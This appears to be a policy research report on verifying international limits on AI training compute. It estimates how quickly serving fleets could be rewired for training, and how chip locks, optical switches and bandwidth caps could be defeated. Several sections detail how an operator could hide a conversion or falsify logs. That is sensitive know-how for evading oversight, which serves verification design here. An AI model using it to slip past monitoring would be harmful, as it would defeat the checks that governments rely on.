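Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would get the entire original Colossus data center, with over 220,000 GPUs, within the month. xAI had moved its training to the second site, and Anthropic badly needed capacity for its users. If Anthropic serves them from Memphis, one of the largest training clusters ever built is now a serving fleet. It presumably still has its training network, so converting it back would require only software changes.

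The handover also gives rare evidence of how fast such a fleet can change its work. SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the capacity as "ramping in May and June 2026" across both sites. That ramp takes weeks, while an operator switching its own machines from serving to training would need an estimated one to three days. But a new tenant has to bring in its own software and security, and the contract may have set the schedule.

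### A full hall instead of an empty one

A serving fleet already has most of what xAI spent its first two months obtaining, including cooling, racked chips, and power, which was xAI's worst bottleneck. If xAI could install 500 racks, cable them and start training in 19 days, an operator whose racks are already installed should in principle need less time.

How much less time a conversion would take depends on what limited xAI's pace. If xAI was mostly waiting for racks to arrive, the cabling alone might have taken only a week or so. If the limit was cabling and testing, which went on alongside the deliveries, already having the racks in place saves almost no time.

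xAI also had an empty factory. It could reserve space for the switches and hang cable trays with nothing underneath. In a full hall, installers work above and between machines that are worth millions of dollars and may be answering users at the time. Amazon's engineers, as noted earlier, find cabling slower and riskier once the racks are in. Kennedy ran into a mild form of the problem when he wanted to look inside one of the Colossus servers and couldn't, because they were all busy with training jobs.

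The doubling of Colossus is the closest thing to a test of whether installation slows when crews work around running machines. xAI installed the second 100,000 GPUs while the first were training, at the same daily pace as most of the first 100,000. But the original four halls were full, so presumably the new machines went into new space and the crews seldom had to work over live racks.

An operator could instead stop serving and switch the racks off. This would avoid the risk of breaking a live service, but users would notice the outage, and workers would still be confined to the same narrow aisles. The operator would also find it harder to get help. NVIDIA, Dell and Supermicro all contributed to Colossus and advertised it afterward, whereas an operator secretly breaking an agreement would have to rely on its own staff or trust outsiders to keep quiet.

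This evidence makes the upper end of the earlier estimate more credible than the lower. About 20 days for 32,768 accelerators, with parts in stock and the building ready, is close to what xAI seems to have achieved with better working conditions but more to install. Ten days for the full three-layer network would be faster than any build on record, though it is more plausible for the much smaller network with one port per tray. A crowded hall could easily push the total to a month. At xAI's later pace, a fleet of 100,000 would take about three months, although xAI spent part of that time waiting for power.

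## Google's data centers: rewiring by hand and by optical switch

Some serving fleets have enough switches and fiber for training, but the links run to the wrong places. Suppose an operator has 32,768 accelerators in 64 groups of 512. Each group has a fast internal network for serving large models, and its 512 outgoing links lead to storage and to the network that carries users' requests. No link joins one group to another, so the operator has to redirect some of the outgoing links before the whole fleet can train one model. Google's engineers have described how they did this in working data centers, first by hand and later with optical switches.

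### Moving fibers at a patch panel

Google fills a new data center with servers over one or two years and enlarges the network as they arrive, according to *Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The top layer of this Clos network must connect evenly to every group of servers, so adding a group means taking some links from the older groups.

If fibers ran directly between the switches, someone would have to pull them across the building each time. Google instead brings them all to patch panels that stand close together. Bundles from the switches plug into the front of each panel and stay there. On the back, short fibers known as jumpers join one socket to another, and a technician changes a link by moving a jumper. The work goes in stages, each covering some of the panels:

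1. Planning software works out the new connections and how many stages the change needs.
2. The network's control software drains the links for the first stage, which means sending their traffic by other routes, and checks that they are empty.
3. Technicians move the jumpers.
4. Every switch announces its identity over its links, and software compares the resulting map with the plan. A second test measures how many bits arrive wrong on each new link. Faulty links go to technicians for repair, and the audit runs again.
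5. The control software returns the links to service, and the next stage begins.

Google rewires in stages to keep the network running. With C equal stages, 1 − 1/C of the capacity remains available throughout, so four stages should leave 75 percent. In practice, Google kept about 70 percent. Keeping 90 percent would take at least ten stages.

In one realistic example, Google adds one group to a network that already has 77. Its original method moves all 28,056 links between the groups and the top layer, in four stages. A program that searches for the smallest change moves only 6,063, in two stages. Across 4,500 simulated expansions, the program cut the average number of stages from 4 to 1.29.

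An operator converting a serving fleet could do all the rewiring in one stage if it stopped serving users first. To keep serving them, it would need several stages, and technicians would be working among live fibers. Google found that technicians sometimes unplug the wrong fiber, so it built an alarm for that mistake.

### How many links training needs

A conversion might require far fewer changes than Google's expansions. All-reduce can run in a ring, in which each group adds its gradients to what it receives and passes the result to the next group. *TOPOOPT* (Wang, Khazraee and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ring works equally well in any order, so the operator can choose the order that suits the existing fibers.

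Suppose each group of 512 accelerators holds four copies of Llama 3.1 405B and averages their gradients internally before passing on one set. In a ring, each group sends about twice the size of the gradients in every step. With 32-bit gradients and Meta's step of 6.2 seconds, that makes

2 × 1,624 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 524 GB/s ≈ 4.2 Tb/s,

which fits on eleven links of 400 Gb/s. A ring of 64 groups then needs 64 × 11 = 704 links. If newer chips finished each step five times as fast, it would need about 3,400. Both figures assume that the exchange overlaps fully with computation, and an operator would want some spare links in case of faults.

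Assuming two minutes per link, twenty technicians could make 704 changes in a little over an hour and 3,400 in about six hours. Moving all 28,056 links in Google's example would take them about two days, working around the clock. If 3.5 percent of the links then needed half an hour of repair each, as assumed earlier for new cabling, the repairs would add another day.

Few published sources say how long the rewiring takes. Zhao and colleagues say that each stage takes "considerable time" but give no figure. Zhang and colleagues say that moving the fibers is the slowest part of an expansion.

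A rule of thumb from a later Google project gives a rough upper limit on how long rewiring by hand takes. In *Gemini*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that changing the topology is practical only if the interval between changes is 100 to 1,000 times as long as the change itself. They also consider monthly changes by hand feasible. A hundredth of a month is about seven hours and a thousandth is about 45 minutes, so they presumably expected a routine change to fit into one working day. This estimate is inferred from their rule, not measured, and a conversion may involve more links than a routine change.

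### Switching light with mirrors

By then, Google had mostly moved on from patch panels. Urata, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mission Apollo* that with so many links, the time needed to rewire and retest them "becomes unmanageable at scale". The paper describes the optical circuit switch that Google designed to replace the panels.

The fibers entering this switch end in a grid of lenses, which turn the light from each fiber into a narrow beam. The beam hits a tiny mirror in one grid, bounces to a second mirror in another, and enters an outgoing fiber. The switch can tilt each mirror in two directions by applying a voltage. By tilting one mirror in each grid, it can send light from any of its 136 inputs to any of its 136 outputs. Two internal cameras monitor the mirrors, and software corrects their angles to lose as little light as possible. The whole movement takes milliseconds.

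The switch redirects light without reading the data, so it can carry data at any speed and stay in place when the equipment around it changes. It draws at most 108 watts. Google's largest networks have 256 of these switches in 32 racks, and the company had made and deployed tens of thousands by 2022.

*Jupiter Evolving* (Poutievski, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2022) compared ten months of topology changes on Google's optical networks with changes at patch panels. The optical switches made changes faster, but by much less than the thousands of times one might expect.

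| | Speedup over patch panels | Time spent on planning and draining, optical | Time spent on planning and draining, patch panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.6× | 38% | 5% |
| Average | 3.3× | 31% | 8% |
| 90th percentile | 2.4× | 27% | 11% |

The abstract's claim that reconfiguration is three times faster refers to the average. None of these figures includes the final repairs to links that still don't work.

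The shares in the table help explain why the gain is so small. The median patch-panel change takes 9.6 times as long as the median optical change, but planning and draining take about as long with either method (0.45 of the median optical change's total time with patch panels and 0.38 with optical switches). Everything else became about 15 times faster at the median, but only about 4 times faster on average. Part of the remaining time goes to testing, and at least 90 percent of the links in a stage have to pass before Google's software goes on to the next. Links can fail because of dirt, loose plugs or aging parts, and a mirror can't fix any of these, which may be why the slowest changes gained least.

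Poutievski and colleagues don't publish the actual times behind their comparison, but they say that putting a new topology into effect takes on the order of an hour. If that is typical of optical changes, the same work at patch panels took very roughly three to ten hours, which is consistent with the upper limit implied by *Gemini*. They also expected that better software could cut the optical time to that of a routing change, which takes seconds to minutes.

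The software, link tests and start of training take one to three days. Changing the topology adds about an hour if the fleet has optical switches. Doing it by hand adds a few hours for a ring and up to three days for a complete rewiring.

However, an optical switch can redirect only the light that reaches it. Google at first installs transceivers for just half the outgoing ports of most groups, because the servers don't need more bandwidth yet. If a serving fleet had too few transceivers to carry gradients, technicians would have to add more and plug in their fibers. Google still moves fibers by hand when it adds optical switches to a network or replaces broken parts.

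### Accelerator pods that change shape

Google also uses these switches inside its training clusters, where they can join many small machines into one large one. The company designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) describes a TPU v4 pod, which in Google's broader sense of the word has 4,096 chips in 64 racks. The 64 chips in each rack form a cube, four chips along each edge, with electrical links between neighbors. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical connections, which link the cube to the 48 optical switches serving the whole pod.

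The scheduler assigns each job one or more cubes and sets the mirrors to join them. A job that needs all 4,096 chips can arrange them in a 16 × 16 × 16 block, a long 4 × 4 × 256 bar, or something in between. The best shape depends on the model. In Google's tests, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained 3.3 times as fast on the bar as on the block, while one with 150 billion ran best on the block.

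The same pod can run 64 separate jobs, one in each rack, with no optical path between them. An ordinary scheduling decision could therefore turn a fleet of single-rack serving machines into a 4,096-chip training machine. Google routinely regroups racks this way, and keeps more than 98 percent of its TPU v4 chips in use partly because any idle racks can work together, regardless of location. If one rack fails, the scheduler can substitute another.

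A single pod of this generation is small by current standards. Liu and colleagues put its computing power at more than one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. Even at its full rated speed, it would need most of a year to do the computation that Meta's 16,384 GPUs did in 54 days. A violator who wanted to finish sooner would have to combine several pods over the data-center network, which offers each chip 50 to 100 times less bandwidth than the links within a pod. At Google, that network also runs through optical switches, so no one would have to move a fiber to join the pods either.

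It is much harder to say how many other operators use optical switches in 2026. Meta was evaluating Wang and colleagues' system for deployment in 2022, but that is weak evidence of what it runs today, and the prototype had only 12 servers. The prototype used a robotic patch panel made by Telescent, in which an arm unplugs a fiber and plugs it in somewhere else. According to Wang and colleagues, Telescent's panels had by then logged over a billion port-hours, equivalent to only about 113 full panels running for a year. Other companies sold mirror-based switches too, so any operator with the money could have bought them. In practice, a verifier would need to check each building, since Google's experience doesn't show what other fleets contain.

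### Hands, robots and mirrors compared

A robotic panel takes minutes per connection, according to Urata and colleagues, and must make its connections one at a time. Wang and colleagues price a 1,008-port panel at about $100 per port and a 384-port mirror-based switch at $520 per port. The table applies these figures to the ring of 704 links and to all 28,056 links in Google's example. The calculations use four minutes per robotic connection, 28 panels working in parallel, and the same twenty technicians as before. The times cover moving the links but not planning or testing.

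| Method | 704 links | 28,056 links | Price of the equipment | What changes in the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpers moved by hand | 1.2 hours | 2 days | Lowest | People work at the panels, and jumpers end up in new sockets |
| Robotic patch panels | 1.7 hours | 3 days | $2.8 million | An arm moves fibers inside the panel |
| Optical circuit switches | Under a second | Seconds at most | $14.6 million | Mirrors tilt inside a closed box |

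The robots are no faster than the crew, but they reduce the number of people who need to come in or know about the conversion. They can also start early. Wang and colleagues propose connecting every server port to two panels through a small two-way switch that costs $25. While one panel carries the current job's traffic, the robot sets up the other for the next job, and then all the small switches flip at once. An operator with this equipment could spend three days preparing a training network while the fleet kept serving users, then change over almost immediately. It would have to buy twice as many panels, which is expensive but still cheaper than using mirror-based switches.

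None of these prices would deter an operator of 32,768 accelerators. Even the mirror-based switches would cost about $450 per accelerator.

### What a camera would miss

Twenty people working at the patch panels for two days would be conspicuous. A ring is easier to hide, because its 704 changes take two minutes each and four people could finish them in a six-hour shift. Technicians visit patch panels for repairs anyway, so a camera that showed only people coming and going might record nothing unusual. But the jumpers stay where the technicians left them, so an inspector with an earlier photograph of the panel, or a list of its connections, could find the change weeks later. A robotic panel leaves the same evidence if the inspector can look inside.

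When an optical switch rewires the network, the fibers look the same before and after. The new topology exists only in the angles of the switch's mirrors and in the software that controls them. Google's switches also lose their connections when the power goes off, so an operator that unplugged them before an inspector's visit would erase the physical arrangement. An inspector who reads the switch's settings learns only how the network is connected at that moment, and the operator could change it an hour after the inspector leaves.

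The switch draws little power, so its power use would not reveal the change either. The remaining evidence is the records of commands sent to the switch. An ordinary topology change at Google should leave traces in many places. *Change Management in Physical Network Lifecycle Automation* (Beauregard, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google uses automated systems to plan and sequence such changes. Google's *Repairing network hardware at scale with SRE principles* (2018) mentions a central service in which all internal tools record the changes they make to working equipment. The packet switches at both ends of a redirected link also detect their new neighbor. To hide a change, an operator would have to make all of these records agree.

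But the operator owns all these systems, so it could falsify the logs as easily as the software alarms described earlier. The logs would be better evidence if the switch copied each command to a recorder that the verifier controls. This is relatively easy to do at an optical switch, because the switch receives only a list of which ports to join. A verifier could read that list without seeing any model, prompt or code.

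The verifier would also need to know which changes are normal. In a TPU pod, the scheduler resets mirrors whenever it gives a job several racks, so most log entries would be routine. The number of racks joined is more informative. If the largest model the fleet serves fits into four racks, the operator would have to explain a job that used 64. In the network between groups, Poutievski and colleagues found little benefit in changing the topology more often than every few weeks, so an unscheduled change there would be easier to spot.

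An agreement could avoid relying on logs by requiring the operator to unplug serving racks from the optical switches, or to replace the switches with ordinary patch panels. Restoring the network would then require someone to reconnect fibers by hand. The operator would also lose much of its capacity for large jobs. Liu and colleagues calculate that, if each server works 99.9 percent of the time, a pod with optical switches can devote 75 percent of its chips to jobs of 1,024 chips, while a pod with fixed links can devote only 25 percent because it cannot swap out a broken rack. They find no difference for jobs that fit in one rack, so a fleet that serves each model from a single rack could give up its optical switches without losing capacity.

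## Chips and racks that cannot join a large network

An operator can plug an isolated rack back into an optical switch, just as it can turn off a limiter or reinstall a network card. Removing the limit would be much harder if it were built into the accelerators, because new cables would make no difference. The operator would have to break the lock on the chips or replace them.

### Locking chips into a fixed set

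In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Kulp and colleagues proposed the fixed set, a group of chips with fast links only to one another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how manufacturers might enforce this limit. The manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod and authorize each one to connect only to the others in it. Each chip would contain a root of trust, a protected circuit used to verify the chip's identity and software. A chip would stop working if it detected altered firmware (built-in software) or an extra chip in the pod. Data could still leave the pod, but only slowly.

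A more flexible version of the proposal, the adjustable cap, would have each chip check the cryptographic identity of any chip it exchanges data with and limit how many partners it accepts. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, could change that limit.

Encryption could enforce either version. If every chip encrypts what it sends to other chips, only chips with the right key can use the data, so whoever issues the keys controls the size of the cluster. NVIDIA's H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and its server's CPU. The H100 would probably need similar circuits for NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other.

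The lock could also sit in the network card. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that cards are well placed to observe large jobs because traffic between servers passes through them. But a card detects only the devices directly connected to it, as O'Gara and colleagues note, so it can't count the members of a cluster. Technicians can also swap cards in a few days. The accelerator would therefore need its own lock to reject unapproved cards.

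### What it would take to undo the lock

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions that a limit can be built into a chip through firmware or dedicated circuits. A firmware limit is much easier to reverse, because anyone who can sign new firmware can lift it across a whole fleet within hours. Normally only the manufacturer can sign firmware, so a government that can give the manufacturer orders could have the limit removed from its own country's chips. An adjustable cap has the same weakness if one government controls the authority that sets it. The chips could require signatures from both sides, but each side would then have to trust that the other had not hidden a way around the check.

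If the limit is in the circuits, the operator has to tamper with some of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry each pod's averaged gradients to the next pod. In the ring described earlier, every pod has to send about 524 GB/s to train Llama 3.1 405B. Eleven H100s with 400 Gb/s links could carry that, so a fleet of 128 pods would need 1,408 compromised chips out of 16,384, or 8.6 percent. That may still be too many if each attack takes days of laboratory work and sometimes destroys the chip.

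The operator might not need to tamper with any chip if PCIe is left open. A GPU can pass its gradients to the CPU, which sends them through an ordinary network card. An H100's PCIe connection carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so nine of a pod's 128 GPUs would be enough to carry the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe as a deterrent, but a small delay would barely slow this traffic. A ring of 128 pods passes data along 254 times per training step, so an extra millisecond each time adds about a quarter of a second to a 6.2-second step. A fixed set therefore also needs a bandwidth cap on PCIe, which would slow model loading just as the external limiters do.

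Some chips might have no fast external links, so the operator would have nothing to unlock. They could only replace the chips or train over whatever slow connection the chips have.

### Serving chips on sale in 2026

No manufacturer seems to sell a fixed set. The closest products are accelerators designed mainly for serving, which an agreement might treat as harmless if they were unable to train. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that such chips were "not all sufficiently limited", citing a blog post describing training on Amazon's Inferentia, a serving chip. They thought some other designs might be limited enough, because these run operations in an inflexible order and lack the operations needed for the backward pass.

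In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for serving. NVIDIA has also introduced a new serving rack, the Groq 3 LPX. It holds 256 language processing units (LPUs), chips that generate tokens very quickly and are based on technology from the startup Groq.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training | Serving and post-training | Fast token generation |
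| High-bandwidth memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB | None |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB | 500 MB |
| Published peak speed | 12.6 petaflops at 4 bits | 10.1 petaflops at 4 bits | 1.2 petaflops at 8 bits |
| Chips in one unit | 9,600 | 1,152, of which 1,024 active | 256 per rack |
| Source | Gupta and Mugazambi | Gupta and Mugazambi | NVIDIA, ServeTheHome |

The TPU figures come from Google's own account, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The LPU's speed is the total for a rack, 315 petaflops, divided by the rack's 256 LPUs. The rack total comes from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026). A petaflop here means a million billion operations a second.

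### Training on Google's serving chip

The TPU 8i can train models. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads", and Gupta and Mugazambi describe the 8i as optimized for post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. Both chips support the same programming frameworks, and ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that existing code runs on both.

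The 8i's peak speed is 20 percent below the 8t's. Its internal network, called Boardfly, needs at most seven hops between any two chips, compared with 16 for a grid-like torus of the same size. That helps when any chip may have to send a token to any other, as in mixture-of-experts serving. The torus suits the training of dense models, in which chips typically exchange data with their neighbors. Google has published no training speeds for the 8i, so the full slowdown from training on it is unknown, but nothing in the design suggests that the slowdown would stop a determined government.

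A single 8i pod is already a respectable training cluster. Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* puts its total memory at 331.8 terabytes. At 16 bytes per parameter, that would hold the training state of a model with about 20 trillion parameters, if nothing else needed the space. Meta's 16,384 GPUs performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 54 days. If the 8i runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4 and reaches 40 percent of its peak, 1,024 active chips could do the same work in

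3.06 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1,024 × 5.05 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 14.8 million seconds ≈ 171 days.

Creative Strategies gives a pod's 8-bit speed as 11.6 exaflops, which would make the chip as fast at 8 bits as at 4. The run would then take about 86 days. Converting the pod requires only software changes, because Google ships it with its fast network in place.

Joining several pods would shorten the run. Gupta and Mugazambi describe Google's new training network, Virgo, only for the 8t, so an 8i fleet may have only the ordinary data-center network between pods. That network might be fast enough. With 16 pods, each step would take about 1.2 seconds, and each pod would need to send roughly 21 terabits per second around the ring. Google pairs every two 8i chips with one CPU, so a pod has about 512 CPUs, and each would send 41 Gb/s. A single 100 Gb/s network card could carry each CPU's traffic, if the switches between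 the pods could handle all the traffic at once.

### Training on Groq racks

The LPX rack would be much worse at training because it has very little fast memory. NVIDIA lists 128 gigabytes across its 256 chips, less than half of what one TPU 8i has. Llama's training state of 6.5 terabytes would fill 51 racks, or about 13,000 chips, whereas slightly more than 80 H100s can hold it. Storing intermediate results for the backward pass would take still more racks. Each rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, which could hold the whole state, but the chips would have to fetch data from it constantly, and NVIDIA doesn't give the transfer speed.

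The racks have enough computing power and plenty of links. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 51 of them would roughly match Meta's cluster, though at 8-bit precision, which not every part of training tolerates. NVIDIA gives each LPU 2.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth to other chips, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes trays with 400 Gb/s Ethernet and 32 optical links between LPUs. According to ServeTheHome, thousands of the chips can work as one large processor.

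Software would be another obstacle, because an operator would have to write a compiler for the backward pass. A compiler schedules every operation and transfer on an LPU in advance, and NVIDIA markets the product only for inference. The fixed schedule itself may not be a serious problem, since most of a training run repeats the same calculation on batches of equal size.

An operator would have little reason to train on the LPUs in an LPX rack, because the rack works alongside GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, the part of the model that uses information from earlier text, while the LPUs do most of the remaining work of generating tokens. NVIDIA contrasts LPX with standalone accelerators for this reason. The GPUs are in Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which NVIDIA (2026) calls "the most versatile training and inference platform". A violator could leave the LPUs idle and train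 on the GPUs.

Scher and Thiergart's judgment therefore still holds for this newer hardware. Google's serving chip can train models with a modest loss of performance, and NVIDIA's is poor at training but is installed alongside GPUs that are good at it. An agreement that exempted hardware sold for serving would exempt some very capable training machines.

A chip that can serve models but cannot practically train them may be possible, but Scher and Thiergart warn that building one could be extremely difficult. The forward and backward passes of training both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which serving also uses. A chip could omit some of the special operations in the backward pass, but a capable violator could approximate them or move them to other chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a chip would take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to produce in quantity.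 They consider it more promising for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to get around the limits and employees may report violations.

### Replacing the accelerators

If an operator has 16,384 accelerators in true fixed sets and cannot break the locks, it needs unrestricted accelerators to build a training cluster. It most likely also needs a training network, since a fixed-set fleet has no use for one.

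If the replacement racks are already in a warehouse and fit the building's power and cooling connections, the swap seems likely to take three to five weeks, including testing and startup. The fleet fills 228 racks of 72. At xAI's early pace of 26 racks a day, crews could install that many in about nine days. Removing the old racks would take about as long, but the two jobs can overlap, and crews can lay fiber at the same time. Some new racks would fit easily. NVIDIA builds LPX and NVL72 racks to the same standard so that customers can plan for one type, which would also make it simpler to replace LPX racks with NVL72 racks.

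Ordering takes far longer, and product launch dates give a rough idea of how long. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) reported LPX's announcement in March, and NVIDIA declared it in full production on August 24, about five months later. LPX was a finished design from a company with priority at its suppliers. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology writes that shipments of NVIDIA's H200 to China will depend partly on advance bookings for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. A buyer without such bookings could plausibly wait four to twelve months.

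All of this assumes that someone still makes unrestricted accelerators. If an agreement required every new accelerator to be part of a fixed set, a violator would have to take old ones from elsewhere or have a factory secretly make unrestricted ones. Restarting production of an old design might take about a year, while a country developing its own design would need several.

| Starting position | Estimated time until a large run works |
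|---|---|
| Manufacturer signs new firmware, training network in place | 1–3 days |
| Unrestricted racks and network parts in stock | 3–5 weeks |
| Unrestricted racks on order | 5–13 months |
| Factory restarts an old chip design | 1–2 years |
| Country develops a new chip | 3 years or more |
| Separate cluster in an empty building, accelerators available | About 4 months, at xAI's pace |
| Separate cluster on an undeveloped site | About 2 years |

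### Building a separate cluster instead

Once an operator has 16,384 unrestricted accelerators, it has little reason to install them in the serving hall. The old fleet's site would contribute only its building, power and cooling to the training run. At the 1.5 kilowatts per GPU that officials expected for Colossus, the new cluster would need about 25 megawatts. If the operator has that much power at another site, it can train there while the serving fleet keeps answering users and passing inspections.

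Using the serving hall saves time only if the other site isn't ready. xAI spent about two months preparing its factory before the first rack arrived, and most companies would need longer. At a site that already has power and cooling, installation should take about as long as in the serving hall, and perhaps less because crews would have no old racks to remove. NVIDIA once advertised its A100 clusters as a complete system that "deploys in weeks", which is roughly consistent with this, though it is a vendor's claim about a much smaller machine.

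When chips can only be networked in fixed sets, the location of unrestricted accelerators matters more than the conversion of a serving fleet. An inspector who knew every rack in the serving hall would still not know about a separate cluster of 228 racks in another city. This supports Scher and Thiergart's recommendation to track chips more than data centers.

### Losses in serving

A permanent limit also restricts honest operators, for example when they need to replace broken chips. If 3 percent of accelerators failed for good each year (an assumed rate), a set of 72 would lose about two a year and eight in four years. A service that needed all 72 would stop at the first failure. One with spare capacity would last longer, but its operator would pay for unused chips. O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips as an open problem. Any procedure for adding a chip could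 also be used to enlarge the set, so a verifier would have to confirm each time that the old chip no longer worked.

The best size for a set is even harder to choose. Serving hardware is moving toward larger groups. Google's pods grew from 256 chips in the previous generation of TPU to 1,152 in the 8i, according to Creative Strategies. Gupta and Mugazambi say the Boardfly network cuts delays by up to half in communication-heavy work, and sets of 128 chips would lose part of this benefit. But on the assumptions used above, 128 TPU 8i chips would need almost four years for a run like Llama's, while a full pod would need less than six months. A set large enough to serve the newest models efficiently may therefore be large enough to train a model that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

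Better training methods make this worse over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a pod that needs 171 days one year would need 57 the next and 19 the year after. Parties could respond by tightening a network limiter, but they could not shrink a set whose size was fixed at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* doubts the long-term value of fixed sets because training across slow links keeps improving.

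### Waiting for old chips to disappear

Fixed sets would also not restrict accelerators already in use. If the total stock of accelerators grows by a factor of G each year and every new chip is restricted, restricted chips reach half of the stock after ln 2 ÷ ln G years.

| Growth of the installed stock | Half of the stock restricted | 90 percent restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1 year | 3.3 years |
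| Grows 50 percent a year | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| No growth, chips replaced evenly over five years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |

The first two rows ignore the retirement of old chips, which would speed up the change somewhat. None of the rows includes the time to design a restricted chip and begin production. If that took two years, restricted chips would make up half of the stock after three to four and a half years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips with strong security would take two to five years, including the time to replace most of the stock. An agreement that slowed the construction of data centers would also slow this replacement, unless governments paid operators to retire working machines.

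Replacing half of the chips would not be nearly enough. If a company owned 300,000 accelerators and had replaced 95 percent of them, the remaining 15,000 would be almost as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Until those were gone, an agreement would still need removable limits on the old chips and someone to monitor the cables.

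## Training on a serving fleet that is never rewired

If the operator trained a model over the slow links it already had, a camera on the cables would show no rewiring. The run would take longer, but because there would be no conversion to detect, conversion time would reveal little about how much warning other governments get. Whether an operator would choose this depends mainly on how much longer the run takes. Published estimates of the slowdown range from 1.5 times to several thousand times, largely because they assume different models and limits.

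### Three ways to send less data

The first is infrequent synchronization, which DiLoCo uses. A pod that trains alone for 100 steps and then sends only the total change needs a hundredth of the traffic of synchronizing at every step, because the total change takes up as much space as one set of gradients. But the pods' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of what they learned. The waste grows with the number of copies. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by the research group Epoch AI, reports that going from one group of chips to eight hurts performance as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation in the review puts the factor at six for 10,000 groups.

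Pods can also compress what they send, because training tolerates small errors in the updates. They can round each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes. Each pod usually keeps what it left out and adds it to a later exchange, so small changes are eventually sent too. According to Epoch AI, one Google method that combined 4-bit rounding with infrequent synchronization needed about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. Compression harms the model somewhat, and few researchers have tested these methods together at large scale.

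The third way is to split the model by layers, so that no pod needs to hold all of it. Each pod passes its intermediate results for every token to the pod with the next layers. This traffic depends on the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and hardly at all on its total size. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so communication takes a smaller share of the time in larger models. The startup Pluralis shrank the intermediate results up to 100-fold while training an 8-billion-parameter model.

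The cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested already allows for a 100-fold saving from each of the first two methods, after which each pod would still need about 13 MB/s. They also considered splitting by layers, with 128 pods training a model 128 times deeper than Llama. Their cap would let through 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the results 100-fold. The higher rate is about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training, but this comparison overstates the effect of the cap, because such a large model would train much more slowly than Llama on any network.

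### What the tests have covered

In their July 2026 test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin could still detect infrequent synchronization by its bursts, because the method they tried sends the whole update at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google that spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into 24 fragments and exchanging one at each step while training continues. An alarm that looks for bursts would have less to detect, but the total traffic is harder to hide. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the July test, one full exchange comes to about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, eight times the alarm's hourly limit.

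Google's method performed about as well as ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips and roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a company blog post, gives a simulated requirement of 0.84 Gb/s across eight data centers, compared with 198 Gb/s for the conventional method. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The simulated figure is slightly below the 1 Gb/s that Lucid Computing would allow a single rack, and 840 times Scher and Thiergart's cap. The requirement changes with model size and chip speed, but Lucid's cap can't be relied on to stop every run of this kind.

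All these models are small. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time. It still judged runs at the largest scale technically feasible. It expected a shortage of chips to limit volunteer networks before bandwidth did, but the operator of a large serving fleet already has the chips.

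### Models too large for one pod

Infrequent synchronization works only if each group of chips can hold a full copy of the model and its training state. Lucid Computing deliberately chose an example model too large for one rack. It has 60 trillion parameters, ten times the company's estimate for the largest current models, and its training state takes up 480 terabytes even in compact number formats. A rack has 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, including the CPUs' memory, so each copy needs at least 16 racks, with its layers divided among them.

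On an open network, each rack would train on about 12,000 tokens a second. Every token crosses the 15 boundaries between racks twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Each crossing carries 32 kilobytes, or about 8.2 if the operator compresses the results fourfold. The random router sends only one message in 16 to a rack with the right layers. To keep up, each rack would therefore need

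12,000 × 30 × 8.2 KB × 16 ≈ 47 GB/s,

which is about 375 times the cap of 125 MB/s. Lucid Computing states the result as a slowdown of at least 350-fold.

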